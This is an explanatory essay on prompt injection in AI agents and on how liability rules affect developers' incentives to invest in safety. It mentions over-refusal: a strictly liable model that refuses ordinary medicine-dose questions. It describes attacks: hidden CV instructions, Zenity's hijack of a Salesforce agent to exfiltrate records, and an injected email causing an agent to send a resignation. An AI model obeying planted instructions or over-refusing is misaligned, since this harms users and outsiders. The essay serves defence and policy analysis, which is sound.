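# Who pays for AI vulnerabilities that cannot be fixed, and what that does to developers' incentives to invest in safety

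## What is an unfixable AI vulnerability, and who could be made to pay for it?

An unfixable AI vulnerability is a weakness in an AI model that no known measure eliminates, although some measures make it rarer or limit the damage. Vendors can patch most software flaws, and customers who install the patch are safe from that flaw. Prompt injection is the clearest exception. An attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from the person using it. The weakness matters more now that businesses run models as agents that can search customer records, send messages and make payments. When an attacker takes over an agent, accident law, contracts and each party's ability to pay determine who bears the loss, and that affects how much anyone will spend on making the weakness rarer.

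### Why prompt injection has no complete remedy

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. A business that builds an application on such a model combines its instructions with the material for the task into a single text, called the prompt. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who instructs a model to assess whether a CV meets a job's requirements. A candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. The model receives both instructions as tokens in one sequence. It has no internal marker that separates the recruiter's command from the CV text it is supposed to judge,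 so it may follow the candidate's instruction instead.

Prompt injection differs from SQL injection, although David C found that many security professionals assume they are the same. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into a web form, and a carelessly written site pastes it into its own query and runs it, which can expose or alter an entire database. Parameterised queries prevent this completely. The programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the visitor's entry separately, as a value, so the database engine can never execute the entry, whatever it contains. This works because a database engine already handles commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so David C sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have an equivalent remedy. The post advises treating the model as a component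 that attackers can always confuse, reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and keeping language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

People who could apply a known fix may not do so. SQL injection has a complete fix, but it took a long time to spread. The attack dates from the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches.

Researchers have tried to give models the missing boundary. They train models to prioritize a business's instructions over anything in the attached material, put markers around that material, and run detectors that look for planted commands. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes markers and written warnings as useful engineering practice but says they don't create a hard security boundary.

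Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) proved a version of this point in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. Their standard is that the way someone encodes a text should never change what the model permits. If a request in plain English does not unlock a tool, the same request should not unlock it when written in a scrambled alphabet or with meaningless characters attached. But trusted and untrusted text pass through the same internal representation, and any test that uses that representation to tell where text came from has a minimum error rate. When the two kinds of text are equally common, that minimum is (1 − d)/2, where d measures how far apart they are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If d is 0.98, even the best test errs once in a hundred times. An attacker can also encode one request in infinitely many ways, while training covers a finite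 number. Therefore, no safeguard that works wholly inside such a model can guarantee the standard.

The theorem rules out a guarantee but leaves open how low the failure rate can go. Pant and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the model's deeper layers. Their result also does not cover designs that process the two in separate parts of the model, or systems in which ordinary software outside the model decides whether a payment or database query goes ahead. "Unfixable" therefore applies only to the models companies now sell and the methods now known. Even better separation would probably not solve the problem completely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an attacker's data can corrupt what an agent does even when the agent ignores every planted command, because the agent may still pass a false value, such as a wrong account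 number from an invoice, to one of its tools.

Individual attacks, however, can often be fixed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes one that the security firm Zenity demonstrated against Salesforce, whose software holds companies' customer records. Zenity's researchers put hidden instructions into a public web form for sales enquiries. When a company's AI agent later processed the enquiry, it followed the instructions, looked up account data such as company names and deal sizes, and sent the data out by a route that Salesforce's filter on outgoing links did not catch. Nobody at the company had to click on anything. Zenity told Salesforce in June 2026, and Salesforce closed the route on August 18. But any agent that reads strangers' text, displays links or images, and can query sensitive records is still open to some attack of the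 same kind.

The companies that train the models do not dispute this. OpenAI, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), compared prompt injection to scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The residual risk is the expected harm that remains after everyone has taken the precautions they are going to take.

Hallucination and vulnerability to adversarial inputs may also belong in this class. A model hallucinates when it produces plausible falsehoods. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six cyber security agencies from five countries, attributes this to training that rewards answers resembling those people rate highly but does not teach the model to recognise the limits of its knowledge. Attackers construct adversarial inputs to make a model misclassify them, for example so that a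 security system passes something dangerous as harmless.

### Who controls what

A victim has little chance of finding, let alone suing, an attacker who plants text in a public form without ever logging in. The loss then falls on one of the parties around the model instead of the attacker, who is the obvious person to pay for it.

The developer trains the model and supplies it to others, and only the developer can change how readily the model follows planted instructions. OpenAI, for instance, trained a second model to attack its own browser agent, then retrained the agent against the attacks that worked. In one successful attack, the second model placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar, later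 programme. This work takes money and computing power, and it benefits every business that runs the model.

The deployer is the business that builds the model into a product or process and runs it. It decides what the agent may read and do, which determines how much damage a successful attack can cause. David C describes the worst case as whatever could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, and passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under that rule, an agent reading a stranger's sales enquiry could not have looked up other customers' deals. It would also have been less useful to the sales team, which is why deployers don't routinely adopt such limits. The six agencies go further and recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive.

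The user gives the deployed system its tasks. OpenAI advises users of its browser agent to stay logged out of accounts the task does not need, to check each confirmation request, and to avoid broad instructions, such as telling the agent to read all their email and do whatever is necessary. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility from the company to its customers, because people can learn to spot a scam but only OpenAI can be expected to repair a technical flaw. The objection is persuasive when the user never sees the hidden text, but less so when the user left the agent logged in to a bank account for no reason.

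The last group is third parties, people who are harmed but have no contract with the developer or the deployer. A person whose details are stored in a supplier's database may not know that an agent can read them, and can do almost nothing to prevent a leak.

Real chains are often longer. Salesforce supplies an agent that other companies run on their own records, so a vendor and an operator share the role of deployer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* asks who should pay when a business builds an agent on a freely available model in a cloud provider's data centre and the agent harms another company. Proof is also difficult. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that victims can struggle to trace a harm to any particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

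### External costs and the rules of liability

Economists call a cost external when it falls on someone other than the decision-maker, who does not compensate them for it. For example, a company may save staff time by giving its agent access to every customer record. If an attacker then uses the agent to steal those records, much of the harm falls on the people named in them. Because the company gets the full savings but bears only part of the harm, it will tend to take more risk than it would if it bore all of the harm. Customers who know a product is dangerous can refuse to buy it or insist on a lower price, but outsiders can do neither because they aren't buying anything.

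Liability is one way to make the party that can reduce the harm pay for it. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) distinguishes two basic rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Courts keep this rule mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Under negligence, the far more common rule, they pay only if they took less than reasonable care. The two rules may have much the same effect when care can eliminate a flaw, since a careful party then has no accidents to pay for. But if the flaw is unfixable, even careful parties cause accidents, and under negligence the victims of those accidents bear their own losses.

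Care here means spending or effort that lowers the chance or size of harm for a given amount of use. Activity level is the amount and kind of use, which is a separate choice. A deployer that filters an agent's incoming email is taking care, while one that decides not to let the agent handle email at all is lowering its activity level.

Several parties can share liability. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a 2026 Colorado law that divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in some discrimination claims over automated decisions. Companies can also shift losses to one another by contract.

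Two problems can weaken any of these rules. The first is moral hazard, which occurs when a party takes less care because it does not bear the full cost of choices nobody else observes. A fully insured deployer might widen its agent's permissions to save time, knowing that the insurer will not notice and will pay for any accident. The second is that a party may be judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay the damages a court may award. A start-up with $3m in assets can lose at most $3m, so it has reason to treat a $10m accident like a $3m one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that large companies can also cause more harm than they can pay for.

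### A worked example

Suppose one developer supplies a model to 100 deployers, each of which runs it as an agent with access to data about outsiders. If no one takes precautions, each deployer faces a 2% chance each year that an attacker will hijack its agent and leak the data. Each accident does $10m of harm to those outsiders, so the expected total is two accidents and $20m of harm a year.

The developer can run a safety programme that costs $4m a year and halves the chance of an accident at every deployer. Each deployer can limit its agent's permissions, which costs $20,000 a year in lost convenience and extra staff time, or $2m for all 100 deployers. These limits also halve the chance of an accident, whether or not the developer runs its programme, but no known measure reduces it to zero.

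| Precautions | Yearly chance per deployer | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $20m | $0 | $20m |
| Developer's programme only | 1% | $10m | $4m | $14m |
| Deployers' limits only | 1% | $10m | $2m | $12m |
| Both | 0.5% | $5m | $6m | $11m |

The total cost to everyone is lowest when the developer and the deployers both act. Even then, an accident happens every two years on average, and the harm averages $5m a year.

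The figures are round numbers chosen for the arithmetic. The 2% is an assumed chance of an accident in a year, whereas tests measure how often attacks on a model succeed. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a worldwide average of $4.99m per breach, and eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives $11.5m for the United States. Those sums are of the same order as the $10m, but they measure something different, because nearly two-thirds of the cost comes from detecting and escalating the breach and from lost business, which are losses to the breached company itself.

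Such losses give a real deployer some reason to be careful even if no victim ever sues. If each accident cost the deployer itself $5m, cutting the chance from 2% to 1% would save it $50,000 a year, more than the $20,000 the limits cost. The example leaves these losses out to isolate the harm to outsiders.

If outsiders cannot recover compensation for that harm, the developer that spends $4m to prevent $10m of damage is simply $4m poorer. A deployer that limits its agent is $20,000 poorer, although it prevents $100,000 of expected harm a year, or $50,000 if the developer has already acted. The outsiders would benefit from both precautions but cannot take either themselves. Courts, contracts and insurers can all change these sums, and the question is whether anyone who can reduce the risk would then gain by doing so.

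## How far can developers reduce a risk they cannot remove?

Developers cannot rule out prompt injection, but during 2026 some made it much rarer. They measure it by the attack success rate, the share of test attacks, or of attacked scenarios, in which the model does what the attacker wants.

### Measured attack success rates

The most detailed public figures come from system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities and safety tests. In July 2026 Anthropic reported how its model Claude Opus 5 and rival models performed on a test of attacks on AI agents. The security firm Gray Swan had built the test with several developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. In an earlier competition, people had used hidden text to try to hijack agents in 28 scenarios and make them do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files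 or making a payment. The test reused 1,130 of their attacks that worked on many different models.

An attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rate was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and 43.9% for another version, Luna. A business choosing among these models could pick one that failed more than twenty times as often as another. Newer models are also not necessarily much safer, since Sol barely improved on the older GPT-5.5's 20.8%.

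Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from an enlarged test with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 failed 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time, and most others failed between 24% and 53% of the time.

| Model | July 2026 test | September 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
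| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

The two columns are not comparable. The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between them because Gray Swan added new attacks and scenarios, and Anthropic changed the set-up so that its misuse filters were running.

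At least one later model has kept these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matches or outperforms Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9.

Safeguards around a model can reduce risk more than a new generation of the model does. In the July card, Anthropic also tested web-browsing agents in 129 scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. Anthropic then turned on what it calls auto mode, in which a detector scans incoming material for planted instructions and a separate classifier blocks dangerous outgoing actions. With it on, no attempts succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.08% succeeded against Opus 4.8, well below the rate for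 Opus 5 without safeguards.

The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, overstates these results. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real use, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers also try attacks that weren't in the test.

### From test results to real risk

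A test with a fixed set of attacks measures only how well a model resists those attacks. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, which learns from its attempts and gets 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. In July, 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. By September, Gray Swan had trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reported that 90.93% of that version's attempts succeeded. Detectors cut the rate to 18.21%, but at least one attempt still worked in every scenario.

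Anthropic reasonably regards this as a stress test, not an estimate of real danger. Gray Swan trained Shade on the scenarios it was later tested on, whereas real attackers usually don't know how a business has set up its agent, and they risk exposure with every failed attempt. But the jump from under 1% to over 90% in about five weeks came mostly from a better attacker. A developer that stops working on the problem can therefore expect its model's robustness to decline, even if the model doesn't change.

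The September card also shows how one safeguard can undermine another. When Anthropic's filter against cyber misuse flags a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger coding test. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Customers get the combination of the two models, and without detectors, attacks on that combination succeeded in 56.87% of attempts.

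Comparisons between vendors are less exact than the percentages suggest. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards aimed at prompt injection, but tested the others through their public interfaces, which may have included such safeguards. If they did, the underlying models are further behind Claude than the figures show. But a rival's finished product may also have protections that its public interface lacks.

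A model's vulnerability also depends on the job it is doing. Attackers given 15 attempts beat Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and none when it used other software tools. VentureBeat reported an even wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model worked through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%.

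An average success rate can hide large differences between scenarios. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%. Some scenarios are probably much weaker than others, so repeated attempts keep succeeding in the same ones. A deployer whose agent resembles a weak scenario faces far more risk than the average.

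None of these rates is the yearly chance of an accident, which also depends on how often attackers try. In the worked example, a deployer with no precautions has a 2% chance of an accident each year. Ten serious attempts a year would produce that figure if each had a 0.2% chance of success, the same as the rate for a single attempt on Opus 5 in July. If the developer's programme halves the rate to 0.1%, the yearly chance falls to 1%. But if attackers then try twice as often, it goes back to about 2%. More attempts take little extra effort, since one planted web page can reach every agent that reads it.

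The assumption that a developer can halve the risk is therefore plausible, and the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% in one generation of Claude Opus was an even larger reduction. It is less certain that the gain will last.

### What the impossibility arguments prove

Some researchers have tried to prove that no defence can be complete. A company could cite their arguments to argue that more spending would have been useless.

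Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, considered filters that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. They proved that such a filter cannot have all three of the following properties:

- It is continuous, meaning that it turns similar prompts into similar prompts.
- It preserves usefulness, meaning that it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, meaning that every prompt is safe after it has passed through the filter.

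The proof assumes that every prompt can be scored by how far it pushes the model towards harmful output, and that the score changes smoothly from one prompt to the next. It also assumes that the space of prompts is connected, which roughly means that there is no gap between the safe prompts and the rest. Suppose that a prompt is safe if it scores below 0.5. The filter must then leave prompts that score 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. These get closer and closer to a prompt that scores exactly 0.5. Because the filter is continuous, it must leave that prompt unchanged too, even though it is unsafe.

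One borderline prompt is a small failure. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues need a further assumption, which is that in some direction the harm score rises faster than the filter can pull it down. Let f(x) be the score of a prompt x, τ the safety threshold, and d the distance from x to the borderline prompt. The filter then fails on every prompt for which

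f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1)d

K limits how fast the filter's output can change as the prompt changes, and ℓ limits how much the score can change for each unit of distance the filter moves a prompt. Two of the three models examined met this condition.

Real prompts are made of separate tokens, so there is no smooth path from one prompt to another. For such prompts, Bhatt and colleagues proved that a complete filter must turn at least two different prompts into the same text. This is hardly a serious limitation, because a filter that replaces every attack with the same refusal does this on purpose. They also list defences their main theorem does not cover, including training, new architectures, filters that block prompts outright, checks on the model's output, and human review. Nor does it cover Anthropic's auto mode, which blocks things instead of smoothly rewriting them. The theorem therefore rules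 out only one narrow kind of perfect filter and does not limit how rare attacks can become.

A filter can only block attacks it recognises, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that recognising them is sometimes impossible. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and the agent cannot tell from the email whether the approval is real. Any fixed rule for handling such statements will therefore either refuse some genuine requests or pay some fraudulent ones.

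They present this as an informal argument, and it assumes the agent cannot check the claim. An agent that could look up the approval in a record that outsiders cannot edit would avoid the dilemma, but someone would have to build and maintain that record. The argument is strongest for tasks where no such record exists, such as answering a stranger's first message to a company.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments suggest that the problem is already practical. Simple attacks on an email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time, but attacks that kept adjusting the story around the request succeeded 96.7% of the time. They also wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, with one email in each pair claiming an authority the user had not given. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector for planted instructions, could barely tell the emails in a pair apart, scoring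 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Extra training against prompt injection made another failure more common. When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary open model wrongly replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority. The version with the extra training wrongly replied to 88.2%. Developers who train mainly against the attacks in public tests may therefore improve their scores more than they improve safety.

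### Restricting what a hijacked agent can do

Developers can also assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and use ordinary software to limit what it can do when that happens. This can provide guarantees, but it makes the agent less useful.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, studied agents that settle on a plan before reading anything untrusted. In one example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent also knows her account number and can fetch web pages, so an instruction planted in the email could make it send the number out in a web address. Dongol's remedy is a fence, software that permanently removes every tool an attacker could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The model can still try to follow the planted instruction, but the software blocks the action.

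Dongol's computer-checked proof shows that a planted instruction then reveals only what the attacker could have learned from an agent that ignores planted instructions. The proof assumes that each instruction triggers a single action and that when the model follows an instruction does not depend on the secrets. It covers leaks but not other harms, such as deleting files, and it does not apply to agents that choose each step as they go.

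An agent without its sending tool cannot answer the email it has just read. One alternative is to ask the user for approval, but the protection depends on what she approves. If Alice approves only the act of sending, an attacker can use her approval to send private data in place of her reply. If she approves the exact words, the attacker can no longer substitute other content, but she has to read every message, which removes part of the reason for having an agent.

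In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) measured the drawbacks of several restrictive designs on 15 open models, most of them small. Their own design, also called CapLite, chooses the agent's actions using only the user's request, before the agent reads anything else. Software then checks that each recipient, amount and destination appears in the request or that the user has confirmed it. An attacker therefore cannot add an action or redirect a payment, but planted text may still affect the wording of a message or the agent's final answer.

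The other designs rely more on the agent's own model. In CaMeL, the model writes a program, and software tracks where each value in it came from. In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the model writes the rules or plan that software then enforces.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 16.66% | 59.4% |
| Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% |
| IPIGuard | 3.12% | 40.1% |
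| DRIFT | 1.54% | 35.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% |

CapLite stopped all 13,935 attacks, but the agents completed fewer than half as many tasks as they did without a defence. Few businesses would accept that loss to prevent harm that mostly falls on outsiders.

Stronger models would probably reduce the loss of usefulness. In 43% of CapLite's failures, the small model had left a necessary action out of its plan, which a better planner would do less often. In one family of models, the share of CaMeL runs without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models grew. Computation need not be an obstacle either, since CapLite processed fewer tokens per task than the undefended agent. But some of the loss comes from the guarantee itself. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice without stating the amount, CapLite must stop and ask, because an attacker might have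 written the invoice.

### Care, activity level and research

Incentives can therefore act on three things, even though no known measure brings the risk to zero.

Developers can reduce the risk a great deal by taking care, as the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna shows, but someone has to keep paying for that care as attackers improve. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how much care a developer has taken, because the same model can fail in under 1% or over 90% of attempts depending on who is attacking.

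Lowering the activity level can remove a risk entirely. A deployer that never lets an agent read strangers' messages is safe from attacks in those messages, whatever model it uses, but it loses the benefit of having them read. Some deployers should make that choice. In the worked example, each agent still causes $50,000 of expected harm a year after both developer and deployer have taken precautions. If the agent saves its deployer only $30,000 a year, switching it off would make everyone together better off.

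The line between care and activity is not always clear. A restriction that still lets an agent do its task is a form of care, but one that stops the agent answering customers also reduces its activity, because the business gets less use out of it.

Research could produce an architecture that keeps instructions and data apart, or restrictive designs that sacrifice less usefulness. In the worked example, precautions and the remaining harm together cost $11m a year. A design that removed the weakness and made the precautions unnecessary would save that full amount, before counting the cost of finding and adopting it. This is an upper limit, because even perfect separation would not let an agent verify that the head of department had approved the refund.

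## What can liability change when some risk always remains?

Negligence and strict liability can give a developer the same reason to take care. But only strict liability makes the developer pay for accidents that happen despite that care, so the choice between the two rules affects how widely a developer sells a risky model and whether it gains by finding a safer one.

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) set out the standard comparison of the two rules. He judged each rule by the benefits people get from their activities, minus the costs of accidents and of preventing them. For simplicity, he assumed that courts cost nothing to run and that people care only about average losses. He also set aside fairness between injurers and victims.

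### Why both rules can produce the same care

Suppose a developer spends x on care. The chance of an accident is then p(x), and an accident does harm h. More care lowers the chance, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The total cost to everyone is

x + p(x)h

x* is the level of spending that minimises this total. Below x*, another dollar spent on care would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, and above x* it would prevent less.

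Under strict liability, the developer pays for its care and for every accident. Its own cost, x + p(x)h, equals the total cost, so it chooses x*.

Suppose that courts applying a negligence rule regard x* as reasonable care. A developer that spends a smaller amount x must pay for its accidents, so its total cost is x + p(x)h, which is more than x* + p(x*)h. A developer that spends x* is not liable for accidents, so its total cost is only x*. Spending more would raise its cost without reducing its liability, so it chooses x* here too.

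The developer therefore takes the same care under both rules, but pays x* + p(x*)h under strict liability and only x* under negligence. The difference, p(x*)h, is the residual risk. If care can eliminate a flaw completely, that term is zero and the two rules cost the developer the same.

In the worked example, suppose the developer can pay any damages and the deployers take no care. The developer's $4m programme cuts expected harm from $20m to $10m a year, so a court that weighed costs against benefits would expect the developer to run it.

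| Rule | Developer's yearly cost without the programme | Developer's yearly cost with it | Harm left with outsiders after the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $4m | $20m |
| Negligence | $20m | $4m | $10m |
| Strict liability | $20m | $14m | $0 |

Either rule gives the developer a financial reason to run the programme. The incentive is stronger under negligence, because skipping the programme costs the developer an extra $16m, compared with $6m under strict liability. The difference matters if many victims never discover which model leaked their data, or cannot prove it. Under strict liability, the programme pays for itself only if victims recover more than 40% of the harm, while under negligence the threshold is 20%. Negligence has a similar advantage when the developer cannot pay its damages in full.

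However, negligence requires courts to know much more. As Shavell points out, a court generally has to know how the chance of an accident changes with care in order to set the standard at x*. Under strict liability, it only has to measure the harm. For prompt injection, the chance of an accident is unusually hard to know because it depends heavily on the attacker.

A court would probably rely on evidence it can observe, such as scores on public tests, and a developer can raise those scores without making its model much safer. Under strict liability, raising scores without preventing accidents would not reduce the damages the developer owes.

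### Activity and research

The number of accidents also depends on the activity level. In an example from *Sharing Residual Liability*, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000.

Let s be the number of deployments and b(s) their total benefit. If each deployment needs care costing x and causes expected harm of p(x)h, everyone together gains

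b(s) − s(x + p(x)h)

One more deployment is worthwhile only if it adds at least x* + p(x*)h in benefits, which is the cost of care plus the expected harm that remains. The developer bears this full cost under strict liability but only x* under negligence, so under negligence some deployments go ahead even though their benefits are less than their total cost. The number of these deployments rises with the residual risk.

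In the worked example, the $4m programme covers every deployment, so an extra one adds nothing to the cost of care. But it adds a 1% chance each year of a $10m accident, or $100,000 of expected harm. Suppose an agent would save its deployer $60,000 a year. Under negligence, the developer can profitably sell the model to this deployer at any price up to $60,000 a year, and society is $40,000 a year worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would have to charge at least $100,000 a year to cover the expected damages, and the deployer would decline.

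Courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both uncommon and dangerous despite reasonable care. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is a mistake. The arithmetic here supports him, because each deployment causes $100,000 of expected harm whether there are a hundred of them or a hundred thousand. The case for restraining the least useful deployments is therefore just as strong when agents are common.

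The rules also differ in how they reward research. Imagine a $4m project with a one-in-four chance of finding a design that removes the remaining risk for five years, provided that the developer keeps its existing programme running. The expected saving is

¼ × 5 × $10m = $12.5m

before any discount for the delay. A strictly liable developer would avoid $12.5m in expected damages, so the project would leave it $8.5m better off. A careful developer under negligence already pays nothing for those accidents. It would spend $4m and gain nothing.

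Under negligence, developers do gain from research that makes care cheaper. If the new design also made the $4m programme unnecessary, the developer would save an expected $5m under either rule, slightly more than the project costs. But it would spend no more than that on research worth $17.5m to everyone together.

Some discoveries would even leave a developer worse off under negligence. Suppose researchers find a precaution that costs $2m a year and removes the last $10m of harm. Courts would come to regard it as reasonable care, so the developer's yearly cost would rise from $4m to $6m. Under strict liability, its cost would fall from $14m to $6m.

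Customers might pay more for a safer model, which would reward safety research under any liability rule. But they would be paying for their own safety, not that of outsiders. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) expects strict liability to lead companies to invest more in research on aligning AI systems and understanding how they work.

That effect is smaller when several developers share the market. A developer responsible for a quarter of the accidents would save only $3.1m in expected damages by spending $4m on the project. To make the project worthwhile, it would need to license the discovery to its rivals or share the cost with them.

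### Can negligence reach the decision to release a model?

These results assume that courts applying negligence look only at how carefully a company carries out an activity. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, thinks this is largely true. He notes that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to others or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to check whether AI companies used well-established safety practices, but not whether developing the system was reasonable in the first place.

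Weil goes further in his manuscript *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (July 2026), which attributes some failures to "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent" (quoted in Ramakrishnan, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He argues that negligence has "no purchase" in such cases because a court cannot name any reasonable precaution that the company should have taken. He still held this view in October, when he published *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

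Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, replies that releasing a model despite a large residual risk can itself be careless. The difference between "too much releasing" and "careless releasing" is mostly a matter of wording. Courts already judge similar decisions. In 2014, Pennsylvania's supreme court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if playing there unavoidably creates a substantial risk.

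Ramakrishnan accepts that courts would not blame a driver for taking a longer, prettier route. People tolerate the ordinary risks of driving, but he sees no similar tolerance for releasing an AI system that may do serious harm. In every case he found over dangerously misaligned behaviour, the developer argued that it had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour.

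Ramakrishnan's argument is more convincing for prompt injection. Weil's description only partly fits this weakness. Nobody can fully prevent it, but a developer knows before release that some attacks will succeed, and its own tests show which kinds of work are most exposed. A court could therefore find it careless to sell an agent for a job where a hijacking would be disastrous.

But both of Ramakrishnan's precedents leave a lot of residual risk with victims. Under one, a model that is worth having for most customers would not count as too harmful for anyone to use. In the other, the cricket case, the House of Lords ruled for the club and against the injured woman because balls left the ground so rarely.

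Suppose that the 100 deployments in the worked example are worth an average of $300,000 a year each, or $30m in total. That is well above the $14m combined cost of the programme and the remaining accidents, so releasing the model is reasonable. If ten of the deployments are worth only $60,000 each, a court could find that those ten were not worthwhile only by weighing each deployment separately, much like asking whether each car journey was worth making.

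Ramakrishnan's reply does not restore the incentive to do research either. Negligence liability can deter a company from releasing a model that nobody should use, but as long as the release is reasonable, a careful developer pays nothing for the remaining $10m of harm and so gains nothing by eliminating it.

Weil also objects that victims will struggle to prove causation. In a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer was careless and that this carelessness caused the harm. If a developer skipped some safety testing, the victim must show that the testing would have prevented the accident, which is difficult when nobody can trace what happened inside the model.

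In the worked example, the programme halves the chance of an accident, so there is a 50% chance that it would have prevented any particular accident at a developer that skipped it. Civil courts normally require proof that something is more than 50% likely. If they applied that rule strictly, no victim could win, and the developer would save $4m a year by skipping the programme.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when they have good evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, this is enough to support a finding that the act caused it. This approach would restore the incentives in the table, but it would help only the victims of careless developers.

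Ramakrishnan would also let juries infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, without further evidence. This inference is less reliable when the flaw cannot be fixed. If half of all developers ran the safety programme, those careful developers would still account for a third of the accidents. Juries that inferred carelessness every time would in effect impose strict liability, and Ramakrishnan acknowledges that his proposal would move negligence somewhat in that direction.

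### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence mainly because strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, although the developer collects only part of the benefit. One of his examples is a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm themselves, it might make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer would pay only if giving the information was unjustified.

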